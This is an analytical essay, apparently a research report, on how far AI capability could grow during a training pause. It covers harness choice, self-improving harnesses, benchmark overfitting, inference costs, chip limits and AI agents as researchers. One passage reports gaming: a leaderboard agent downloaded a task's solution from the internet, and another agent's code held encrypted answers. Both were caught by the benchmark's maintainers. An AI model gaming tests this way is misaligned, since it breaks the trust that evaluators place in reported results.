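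The finding is weaker than it looks. A single agent's score depends on how easy the task is as well as how good the model is. The terms that multiplied a general measure of model intelligence by measures of coordination were small and could easily be due to chance. With only six benchmarks, the −0.236 itself was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities within each benchmark.

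### Good and bad pairings

Much of the interaction between models and harnesses has little to do with how strong either is. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, plus Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in a harness called OpenHands and 30% in a simpler one called PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Testing the two models in only one of these harnesses would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

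The causes can be mundane. PI does not stop a command that runs too long, so an agent can wait forever for it to finish. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands and did well there. Kimi K3 often sent badly formed tool requests. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and this ended 48 of Kimi's runs. Kimi did best in openJiuwen, which does more to keep a run going after a mistake.

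The interaction residual measures how well a model and a harness fit together. It is the pair's actual score minus the score expected if their separate effects simply added up. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks. Kimi K3 averaged 66.0 across harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code harness averaged 65.9 across models, and the overall average was 65.0. The expected score for Kimi K3 in Claude Code was therefore about 67 (66.0 + 65.9 − 65.0), but it scored 60, a residual of −7.

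Stronger models' scores generally varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and the spread of its scores. This fits the substitutes view, but the average score gives credit for half-finished work. The average scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, varied by no more than 7 points across the seven harnesses, while the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points. Customers usually want the whole job done, so harnesses may matter more to them than the average scores suggest. However, Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once per task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) repeats its runs to separate the variation between repeats from the interaction between model and harness.

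The residuals also don't follow a simple rule. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 52,000 runs and measured how reliably each pair finished a task in the normal way, whether or not the answer was right. Some pairs beat the prediction from their averages on one benchmark and fell short of it on another. Using a single *k* for all work is therefore a large simplification.

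Despite these mismatches, the model still matters a lot. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. That ratio depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose, and a wider range of models would raise it. Their statistical analysis also assumed that the two effects are additive, so it can't show whether models and harnesses strengthen each other.

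The jump in capability at the end of a pause may be smaller if engineers have spent two years adjusting a harness to one unchanging model, because the harness might not suit the next model at first. The loss would probably be modest. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex on six other models, and all six improved on a set of command-line tasks, by between 4 and 23 percentage points. A company about to release a new model would also have time to adjust the harness beforehand.

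### Models that improve their own harness

A better model could also build better harnesses. In the toy model, if *h* grew each year by half of *m*'s value at the start of that year, freezing *m* for two years would leave 22% of the growth, down from 27%.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program that prompts a language model for ways to improve a piece of code and keeps the best answer. Then they ran the program on its own code and judged each new version by how well it improved solutions to a small puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in noisy strings of bits.

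With GPT-4, the program got better on average over several rounds. One improved version also beat the original on five tasks it had not been developed for, raising the score on one kind of logic puzzle from 21% to 75%. With GPT-3.5, the program got worse on average, and only 3 of 25 runs improved it by at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but it implemented them too simply or incorrectly. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead, so the difference came from the changes each model made to the program.

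*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) tested the same idea with recent models. Each model started with a 49-line harness and went through five rounds of attempting 60 tasks, reading the records and rewriting the harness. On new tasks of the same kinds, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 gained about 5 points, which brought their harnesses level with those built by professional engineers. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished with a lower score than it started with.

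This looks like strong complementarity, but the same model both wrote the harness and worked in it, so a weak result could come from doing either job badly. Lin and colleagues tested the two jobs separately and found that almost any model could write the harness. Across three benchmarks, the best and worst of seven harness writers never differed by more than 3.1 points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced larger gains than Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark.

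Lin's and Xu's results may disagree because the models' jobs differed in difficulty. In Lin's study, the models mostly added written skills rather than changing the tools or the working loop, whereas Xu let the models rewrite the program that ran them. A small model can more easily write down a useful lesson from a failed task than rebuild a program without breaking it.

During a pause, people could still use the best existing model to write harnesses for all the others. Xu found that five rounds were enough to match the professionals, so harness work could continue without new models. It would miss any speedup from those models, and the evidence so far doesn't show how large that speedup would be.

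### Training a model inside its harness

In the toy model, *m* and *h* are separate, but developers increasingly train a model in the harnesses where it will work, as Xiaomi did. Li and colleagues describe Polar, a system that runs RL through existing harnesses without changing them. Training one model this way added 22.6 points through Codex but only 0.6 through Qwen Code, its own developer's harness.

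The model had probably learned to use Qwen Code before Polar's training began, so it had little left to learn there. In Codex, it had to learn a different set of tools. The 22.6-point gain came from new weights but depended on the harness, so dividing the gain between the two makes little sense.

Training of this kind does not always make a model work best in its developer's harness. Li and colleagues found that Claude did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had models improve other agents' harnesses while working in either their developer's harness or a shared one. The models did better in the shared harness in 11 comparisons and worse in 9. On one set of tasks, though, both GPT models did clearly better in Codex.

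A limit on pretraining alone would let companies keep training an old pretrained model to use each new harness. A model that failed to load three-quarters of the skills it needed could learn to load them, and would then benefit from harness improvements that had not helped it before. If the limit covered all training, engineers would have to design each new harness around what existing models could already use.

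## How much better a fixed model can get

How far deployed AI could improve without new weights depends on how much of a finished model's ability people have yet to use. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2023, and their results range from no detectable gain to a score more than five times as high. Much of that variation comes from differences in how good the harnesses were to begin with.

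### Gains in units of training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training and sorts them into five types. Tools let a model search the web or use a calculator. Prompting changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved problems. Scaffolding, the paper's term for harnesses, organises the model's work into steps. Solution choice means generating several answers and picking one. Data techniques produce better material for fine-tuning.

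Ten points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten points on a reading test, so the researchers converted each gain into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 40% on a test, and a new prompt raises its score to 50%. The researchers estimate the compute *C*′ that a model of the same family would need to score 50% without the prompt. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

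Davidson and colleagues examine LATS, a harness that has the model write several candidate programs, tests them, prompts the model to reflect on the failures and continues from the most promising candidates. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Common estimates of training compute are about 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 would have needed more than ten times its training compute to do as well without LATS. But LATS uses many more model calls. They estimate that it generates five candidates at each of eight steps and calls the model twice for each candidate, which makes 80 calls instead of one.

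Even this case is less solid than it looks. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, reports that LATS raised GPT-3.5's score from 48.1% to 86.9%. But four papers gave GPT-4's own score as anything from 67% to 87%, so GPT-3.5 with LATS may only have matched it. The paper also reports that LATS's developers thought the method multiplied inference cost by about 168, twice the earlier estimate.

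Most of the techniques in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Epoch AI, which collaborated on the study, summarised the gains as worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute at less than 1% of the cost. The 1% is the one-time cost of fine-tuning. Some techniques also made every answer up to about 100 times as expensive.

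These numbers are weaker evidence about a fixed model than the headline suggests, because many of the techniques change the weights. All the tool and data techniques the researchers measured involved fine-tuning, which a limit on all training could forbid. The main techniques that leave the weights alone are solved examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and harnesses like LATS. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of about 9 on some maths tests with Google's PaLM models, but that figure is exaggerated because the largest PaLM had too little training for its size. Lifland and colleagues put the gain at about 1.5 on several tasks with better-trained models.

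The gains are also limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, had a gain above 20 on maths and factual questions and none on translation. A huge gain may only mean that extra training compute does little for a particular task. If a model ten times larger is barely better at arithmetic, adding a calculator will look like an enormous advance. By one estimate, fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers and then taking the most common answer had a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high.

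Nobody had tested how well the gains combine, so Lifland and colleagues guessed for a forecast they made for SaferAI, which assesses AI risks. They ranked the five types of technique by size of gain, counted the largest gain in full, raised the next to the power of 0.6, the next to 0.36, and so on. Their totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying these would give a combined gain of 860 million, while their formula gives about 45,000.

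By this estimate, the combined gain had grown about tenfold a year, or between 4-fold and 40-fold under other assumptions about overlap. The tenfold figure exceeds the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute. But it allows techniques that use up to 10% of the original training compute and 100 times the inference compute, and the forecasters warned readers not to take it too seriously. They also expected diminishing returns on a fixed model, noting that no collection of techniques is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

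### OpenAI's training and METR's harness

METR (2024) directly compared training with harness work, using 195 tasks that ranged from estimation questions to repairing a server. Nobody had used these tasks while developing the agents. In a simple harness, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 scored 5%. OpenAI's post-training raised the score to 30% in the same harness, an improvement about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

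METR's staff then tried to improve the harness by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and having a second model choose among eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. With the same model, two popular harnesses of the time, AutoGPT and an agent built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

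The comparison may overstate the gain from training, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also tried a limited set of techniques and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Still, a team that knew the model well and wanted a better harness gained 8 points, while OpenAI's training had added 25.

### Coding agents in 2026

Since then, companies have put far more work into harnesses, especially for programming. METR (2026) tested whether that work helps on the long tasks it uses to compare models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a harness with little beyond the basic loop. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which copies of the model propose actions and rate them.

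Neither commercial harness did detectably better than the one it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The commercial harnesses may have done no better partly because they are meant for programmers who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering to save its changes, though there was no user to reply.

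Other tests found larger differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Opus 4.5 scores of 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. On the easier SWE-bench Verified, the choice of harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. Claude Code thus added 9.5 points over one standard harness but nothing over METR's, though the tasks also differed.

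The official results from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, let readers compare harnesses and new models on the same test. Its staff ran several models both in Terminus 2, a neutral harness, and in the harness made by each model's developer.

| Model | Score in Terminus 2 | Score in its developer's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | +3.6 |
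| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

Moving Opus 4.7 into Claude Code added 3.6 points. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which the staff tested four weeks later, added 8.5 points in Terminus 2 and 9.2 in Claude Code. The new model therefore added more than twice as many points as the better harness.

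Differences of this size are common across current models. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses. A model's score typically differed from its average by 1.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the best and worst of four harnesses were 8.7 points apart after adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty.

### The largest jump

The largest gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games. Agents get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by playing (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Frontier models scored below 1% when the test appeared in March.

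The official harness handicapped some models. It discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model also wrote a sixth as many tokens.

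GPT-6 Astra gained even more on a separate, semi-private set of games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% in the official harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in a harness with the same two features, for about $19,000. At the low reasoning setting, switching harnesses raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the second harness.

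ChatGPT and Codex already kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, so customers did not gain 37 points from this. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize used a standard setup without such features to compare models fairly. The experiment is good evidence that a poor harness can hide most of what a model can do. But during a pause in training, only people with a harness that poor could gain this much.

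New models also raised the score in the official harness, from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra in the poor harness did better than Sol in the good one, although the two scores come from different sets of games.

A result from Strands Agents, an open-source harness project, suggests the opposite. The project reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). If the scores are comparable, the harness brought Opus 5 close to what Astra later achieved. However, the project was testing its own product and may have used different games from those behind the official score.

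### Programs that search for better harnesses

Automatic search should give some idea of what a determined team could find during a pause, because a program can try dozens of harnesses in the time an engineer takes to try a few. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent the code, scores and full records of every harness tried so far and asked it to write better ones. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and took a few hours. *SelfSearch* (2026) let agents revise themselves for ten generations without a reward signal. *MemoHarness* started from Codex and chose its final harness using tasks separate from the test tasks.

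| Model | Test | Before | After | Change in inference cost, where known | Held-out test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.9% or 74.7%, in two existing harnesses | 76.4% | – | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28.3% or 33.7%, in the same two | 37.6% | – | No |
| Average of five models | 200 olympiad-level maths problems | 34.1% | 38.8% | Longer prompts, with retrieved solutions | Yes |
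| GPT-OSS-120B | Three text-classification tasks | 40.9% | 48.6% | 11,400 tokens of added text instead of 50,800 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Part of Terminal-Bench | 72.2% | 80.6% | – | Yes |
| A GPT model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 3.1% higher, without the cost of the search | Reward-free search |
| A DeepSeek model | 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 81.7% | 86.7% | – | Reward-free search |

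Every search found an improvement, and the two comparisons that include running costs show that better scores need not be much more expensive. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. Lee and colleagues began their search from both Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, a harness engineers had built by hand. With Opus 4.6, the new harness scored 13.5 points higher than Terminus 2 but only 1.7 points higher than Terminus-KIRA, so a user of Terminus-KIRA already had most of the improvement.

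The maths result has the same problem. The new harness looked up similar problems in a library of more than 500,000 solved ones, which raised the average score by 4.7 points. A standard text-search method using the same library raised it by 3.4 points, so searching for a new harness added 1.3 points.

The gain reported in *MemoHarness* is less certain than its percentages suggest. The scores are consistent with a test of 36 tasks, of which the model would have solved 29 instead of 26. But the resulting harness also added 5.9 points on SWE-bench Pro.

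### Lucky winners and leaked answers

Lee and colleagues used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to search for a harness and to measure its final score, as did *Task-CoEvolve*. Both reasonably argue that the benchmark is small and costly, and that splitting it would leave too few tasks to guide the search. But the search then picks harnesses that suit these particular tasks or were merely lucky on them.

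Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, and a model has an even chance of solving each of the 89 tasks in any of them. If each harness is run once, its score will typically be about 5 points above or below 50%, and the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. A team that reported only the best score would appear to have gained 8 points from changes that had no effect. This apparent gain is smaller if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, as real models often do, but it grows with the number of harnesses tried.

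*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) searched on 50 tasks, then ran the most promising agents three times on the full benchmark and found that the search scores did not reliably identify the best one. *Evo-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by improving a harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on another that the search never uses.

Some leaderboard entries had worse faults. The highest score for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 81.8%, from a harness called ForgeCode, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the public code. The Terminal-Bench team found that ForgeCode's agent had downloaded a solution from the internet in several runs, and changed those runs to failures. It also removed another company's agent from the leaderboard because the agent's program contained encrypted solutions.

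Scores can also rise because someone repairs the test. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in May, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code then scored about 12 points higher with the same weights and harness. A graph combining the old and new scores would show rapid progress that didn't happen.

### Harnesses that buy more inference

A harness can also score better simply because it uses more computation. LATS, an extreme case, makes at least 80 times as many calls. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Its comparison of models in the same type of harness suggests that how well an agent can use a larger budget depends on the model.

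Time limits cause a similar confusion. *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to the Terminus 2 harness lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, because the model could still solve the tasks with Terminus 2 but took longer.

Using more tokens does not guarantee a better result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a model that scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A careless tester could easily have attributed that 54-point difference to a better harness.

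Good harnesses can also save a lot of compute. *Same Model, Different Harness* limited a coding agent to a context window of 20,480 tokens and about eight minutes per attempt. A harness that shortened old tool results and interrupted repetitive work raised the number of problems solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. This is a large gain for someone running a model on modest hardware, but it may not carry over to agents with much larger context windows.

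Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared the cost and accuracy of 18 models in different harnesses. In the best cases, switching from a general-purpose harness to one made for the task gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in AI algorithms cuts the price of a given level of performance tenfold a year, so the switch would be worth about two years of progress. They caution that their results depend on which general-purpose harness they started from, and that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

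### After the first few months

A pause would give engineers years with the same model, so the most useful evidence would be a record of one model's best score each month, continuing long after its release. Almost no such records exist. Gundlach and colleagues had too few dated results to tell whether harnesses were improving over time, and Terminal-Bench has only partial records.

GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex at the beginning of May. In a later list from the data company Snorkel AI, which includes GPT-6 Astra's September result, GPT-5.5's best score was still in Codex, at 83.2%. Opus 4.8's best score was unchanged at 78.9% in Claude Code, and Astra scored 87.4%. Over about four months, a new model raised the top score, but no new harness raised the old models' scores.

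The flat line may understate how much a better harness could have improved GPT-5.5. Few teams enter an old model in a leaderboard, and a company that found a better harness for GPT-5.5 might have kept that harness private. Competition between harness makers did help an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a little. It scored 75.1% in a simple version of Codex, 77.3% in a harness called Droid and 78.4% in one called SageAgent, according to Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

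Automatic searches also tend to make their gains early. In *MemoHarness*, the Terminal-Bench score peaked at 83.3% in the fourth round, while the harness the search finally chose scored 80.6%. On text classification, Lee and colleagues' method needed four trials to match the next-best method's result after 60. The flat results from 35 versions of Qwen Code fit this pattern. None of these records is long enough to rule out a later breakthrough, but they look more like a quick gain followed by a plateau than like steady growth.

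### Harness gains in months of model progress

The strongest result in favour of harnesses is that Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the harness that Lee and colleagues found. Its next two successors, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, scored 68.5% and 70.0% in a plain harness, Terminus 2, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Part of the older model's lead must come from tuning its harness on the test itself, and users of the newer models could have adopted a better harness too.

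New models soon made up the difference. On the repaired version of the test, Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% in Terminus 2 at the start of May. By the start of October, Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% in the same harness, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. That is a gain of 21.5 points in five months, or about 4.3 a month.

At that rate, the 3 to 5 points that most developers' harnesses added equal about a month of progress in models. The 11-point gain in *SelfSearch* equals two and a half months, and the 13.5 points that Opus 4.6 gained over Terminus 2 equal about three. The conversion is rough because two groups ran the tests and scores rise more slowly as they approach 100%. If models improved more slowly, the same harness gain would equal more months of progress.

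For a model that already works in a good harness, the evidence supports a further gain of 0 to about 10 percentage points on software tasks. Gains of 25 points or more have mostly come from fixing a harness that discarded the model's work or connected the model badly to the test. Tasks that need a tool or database the agent lacks are an exception, because access can raise the success rate from zero to a useful level.

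If engineers could improve a fixed model only once, by the equivalent of three months' usual growth on command-line tasks, users would get about a quarter of the usual growth over a year without new models and about a twentieth over five years. Keeping up the usual pace would take another gain of that size every three months, and nobody has yet shown a fixed model improving at that rate for even one year.

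## Whether progress outside pretraining needs the compute that pacing would limit

Better harnesses seem able to replace only a small part of the growth that new models bring. But under a limit on large pretraining runs, developers could still do more RL, fine-tune small models on the output of large ones, run models for longer on each task and look for ways to train with less compute. All of this takes chips, though in very different amounts, and some limits would leave far more chips for it than others.

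### What each source of progress consumes

Testing harnesses is cheap compared with RL training. The automatic search by Lee and colleagues tried about 60 harnesses in a typical run. Trying each one once on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks would take 5,340 attempts, or about $20,000 at the $3.69 a task given earlier for Claude Fable 5.1. Xiaomi's RL run cost about 130 times as much. A limit on chips would have to be extremely tight to stop harness testing on this scale.

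Fine-tuning also takes little compute when a stronger model supplies the examples, a method called distillation. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that distillation can multiply a small company's computing power severalfold, and that Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it illicitly. But if the strongest models stopped improving, distillation alone would not take smaller models much past them. The smaller models could still keep catching up for a while, which would make capable AI cheaper.

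Scaling up RL adds little to total training compute until RL uses about as much as pretraining. For a model with 100 times as much pretraining as post-training compute, the first tenfold increase in post-training raises the total by only 9%, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that developers could not keep increasing RL as fast as they had been for much more than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also estimated that the pace could last about another year. After that, a company would have to buy many more chips or divert them from other uses to keep up the pace.

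RL also needs environments in which the model can practise tasks. Transformer compares them to video games that award points for good results. Developers can generate them most easily for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so a company with plenty of spare chips might still run short of useful tasks in law or management.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running frontier models was rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were getting bigger and reasoning for longer. If most of the extra capability users got came from this higher spending, a shortage of chips would quickly slow its growth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds little sign that it did in data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Even with a strict limit on the AI's cost, that length still doubles about every three months. It cautions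 that models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make AI look less expensive than it is.

Research on better training methods takes the most compute of these sources. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's total research compute budget would nearly double in 2025, to $9 billion. A rule that covered only final runs would not limit most of this spending.

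### One stock of chips under two limits

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. It uses 50,000 to serve customers, 20,000 for pretraining, 15,000 for RL and 15,000 for other experiments, including harness tests. This split is invented. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The table shows what the company would have a year later if its own capacity grew at that rate, measured in thousands of today's chips.

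| Use | Now | No limit | Pretraining held at today's level | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' inference | 50 | 130 | 150 | 50 |
| Pretraining | 20 | 52 | 20 | 20 |
| RL | 15 | 39 | 45 | 15 |
| Other experiments | 15 | 39 | 45 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 260 | 260 | 100 |

Holding pretraining at today's level frees 32,000 chips. If the company divided them proportionally among its other uses, each would have 15% more chips than it would have had without a limit. If it gave them all to RL instead, RL would have 71,000 chips, nearly five times as many as now.

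With no new chips, each use gets 38% of the chips it would have had. The company can still favour RL, but only by taking chips from another use. Even if it moved all its pretraining chips to RL, RL would have 35,000, fewer than the 39,000 it would have had with no limit. A cap on chips therefore slows both pretraining and its alternatives, whereas a cap on pretraining frees chips for the alternatives. The hardwired pause would be even tighter, because the number of older chips would gradually shrink.

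OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes a small real example of freed chips being used for other work. On 7 August, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the RL work OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by about 2%.

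OpenAI's broader restrictions in July had a much larger effect. They also covered the other models that researchers could switch to in August, and RL compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work around the new controls.

We can't tell from one week of chip allocations whether the replacement work was as valuable. Researchers presumably moved to their second-best ideas, so progress probably fell by more than 2%, even though the chips stayed in use.

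Capacity for running agents also depends on the kind of chip. Epoch AI found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year that ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, where newer chips seem to have improved more. A ban on new chips would end both kinds of growth, but a ban on new data centres would still allow some, because a company could replace the old chips in its existing buildings with new ones.

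### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

When inference gets cheaper, a fixed budget buys more attempts or longer reasoning. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. A strict pause on training would stop one of the main causes of this fall, the arrival of new models that do the same work for less.

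Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 it cost an o3 model about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Chip prices fell by far less than this 750-fold drop, so the rest had to come from a better model, better software for serving it and lower profit margins.

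Roodman and Bye also say that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. If AI's price falls 13-fold a year, computing's price would fall about 1.5-fold a year (13 to the power of 1/6). Changes in models, serving software and margins would together account for the remaining factor of about 8.5 a year.

*The Price of Progress* separates the causes of an earlier, slower fall in price, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It looks only at open models, which many companies can sell, to reduce the effect of competition between sellers. It then removes the decline in hardware prices and attributes the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to more efficient algorithms. Hardware and competition would account for the other 1.7-fold to 3.3-fold.

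Some of the 3-fold change may come from serving software that makes any model cheaper to run, and engineers could keep improving that software during a pause. But much of it probably comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer weights or fewer steps. For example, The Decoder reports Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 5, which has new weights, performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer compute steps on average.

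A reasonable guess is that under a strict pause the price of a given ability would fall between 1.5-fold and 3-fold a year instead of 13-fold. In the earlier example, an even chance of solving a problem cost about $255 with a model that succeeds on 1% of its tries. After two years, the price would be $113 at the slower rate and $28 at the faster one, compared with about $1.50 if the 13-fold fall continued. Users of a fixed model would still get a real improvement, but a much slower one than usual.

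The remaining fall in cost might also slow, since profit margins can shrink only so far. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish account of Epoch AI's report, says the fall went from 66% a quarter at first to 32% two years later, which is equivalent to going from a 75-fold fall a year to just under 5-fold. On some benchmarks the cost stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, which fits new model releases better than gradual improvements in chips.

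All of this assumes that chips remain plentiful. If a government capped their supply while demand kept rising, sellers might charge customers more throughout the pause, even as each answer took less computing to produce.

### Agents as researchers

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, published in November, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

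Success rates by type of work are more informative about a pause than the averages are. Two of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report.

| Work | Agents' success rate | Use during a full training pause |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Almost none |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Helps with any remaining research |
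| Launching training runs | 35% | Almost none |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | Better tests for harnesses |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% | Cheaper inference |

Agents are best at monitoring training, which a full pause would make unnecessary, and worst at writing serving code, which would become more valuable. Existing agents can still help write that code under supervision, and a 25% success rate may be enough where tests can reject the failures. But engineers would have to write much of it themselves unless better harnesses made the agents more reliable.

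Agents also use a lot of compute. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At the median rate, a team of 100 would take 11 days to use agents worth as much as Xiaomi's RL run cost. Infobae reports that each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

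Existing models can improve harnesses. Xu's self-revising agents matched professionally built ones after five rounds. But models may soon run out of improvements they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low apples, which are the easy improvements, and people then have to reach the higher ones. During a pause, nobody could train a new model to find the harder improvements. A better harness might help existing models find a few more, and people's own discoveries could bring others within reach.

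Work on training methods requires more judgement. Two pretraining researchers told OpenAI that Codex had contributed to ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of them credited it with key insights. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring, however, credited people with all the main ideas. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute gave agents the questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in credits and computing power, and six days. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both results. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped their most ambitious targets within a day, and they finished with more than half their model credits unspent.

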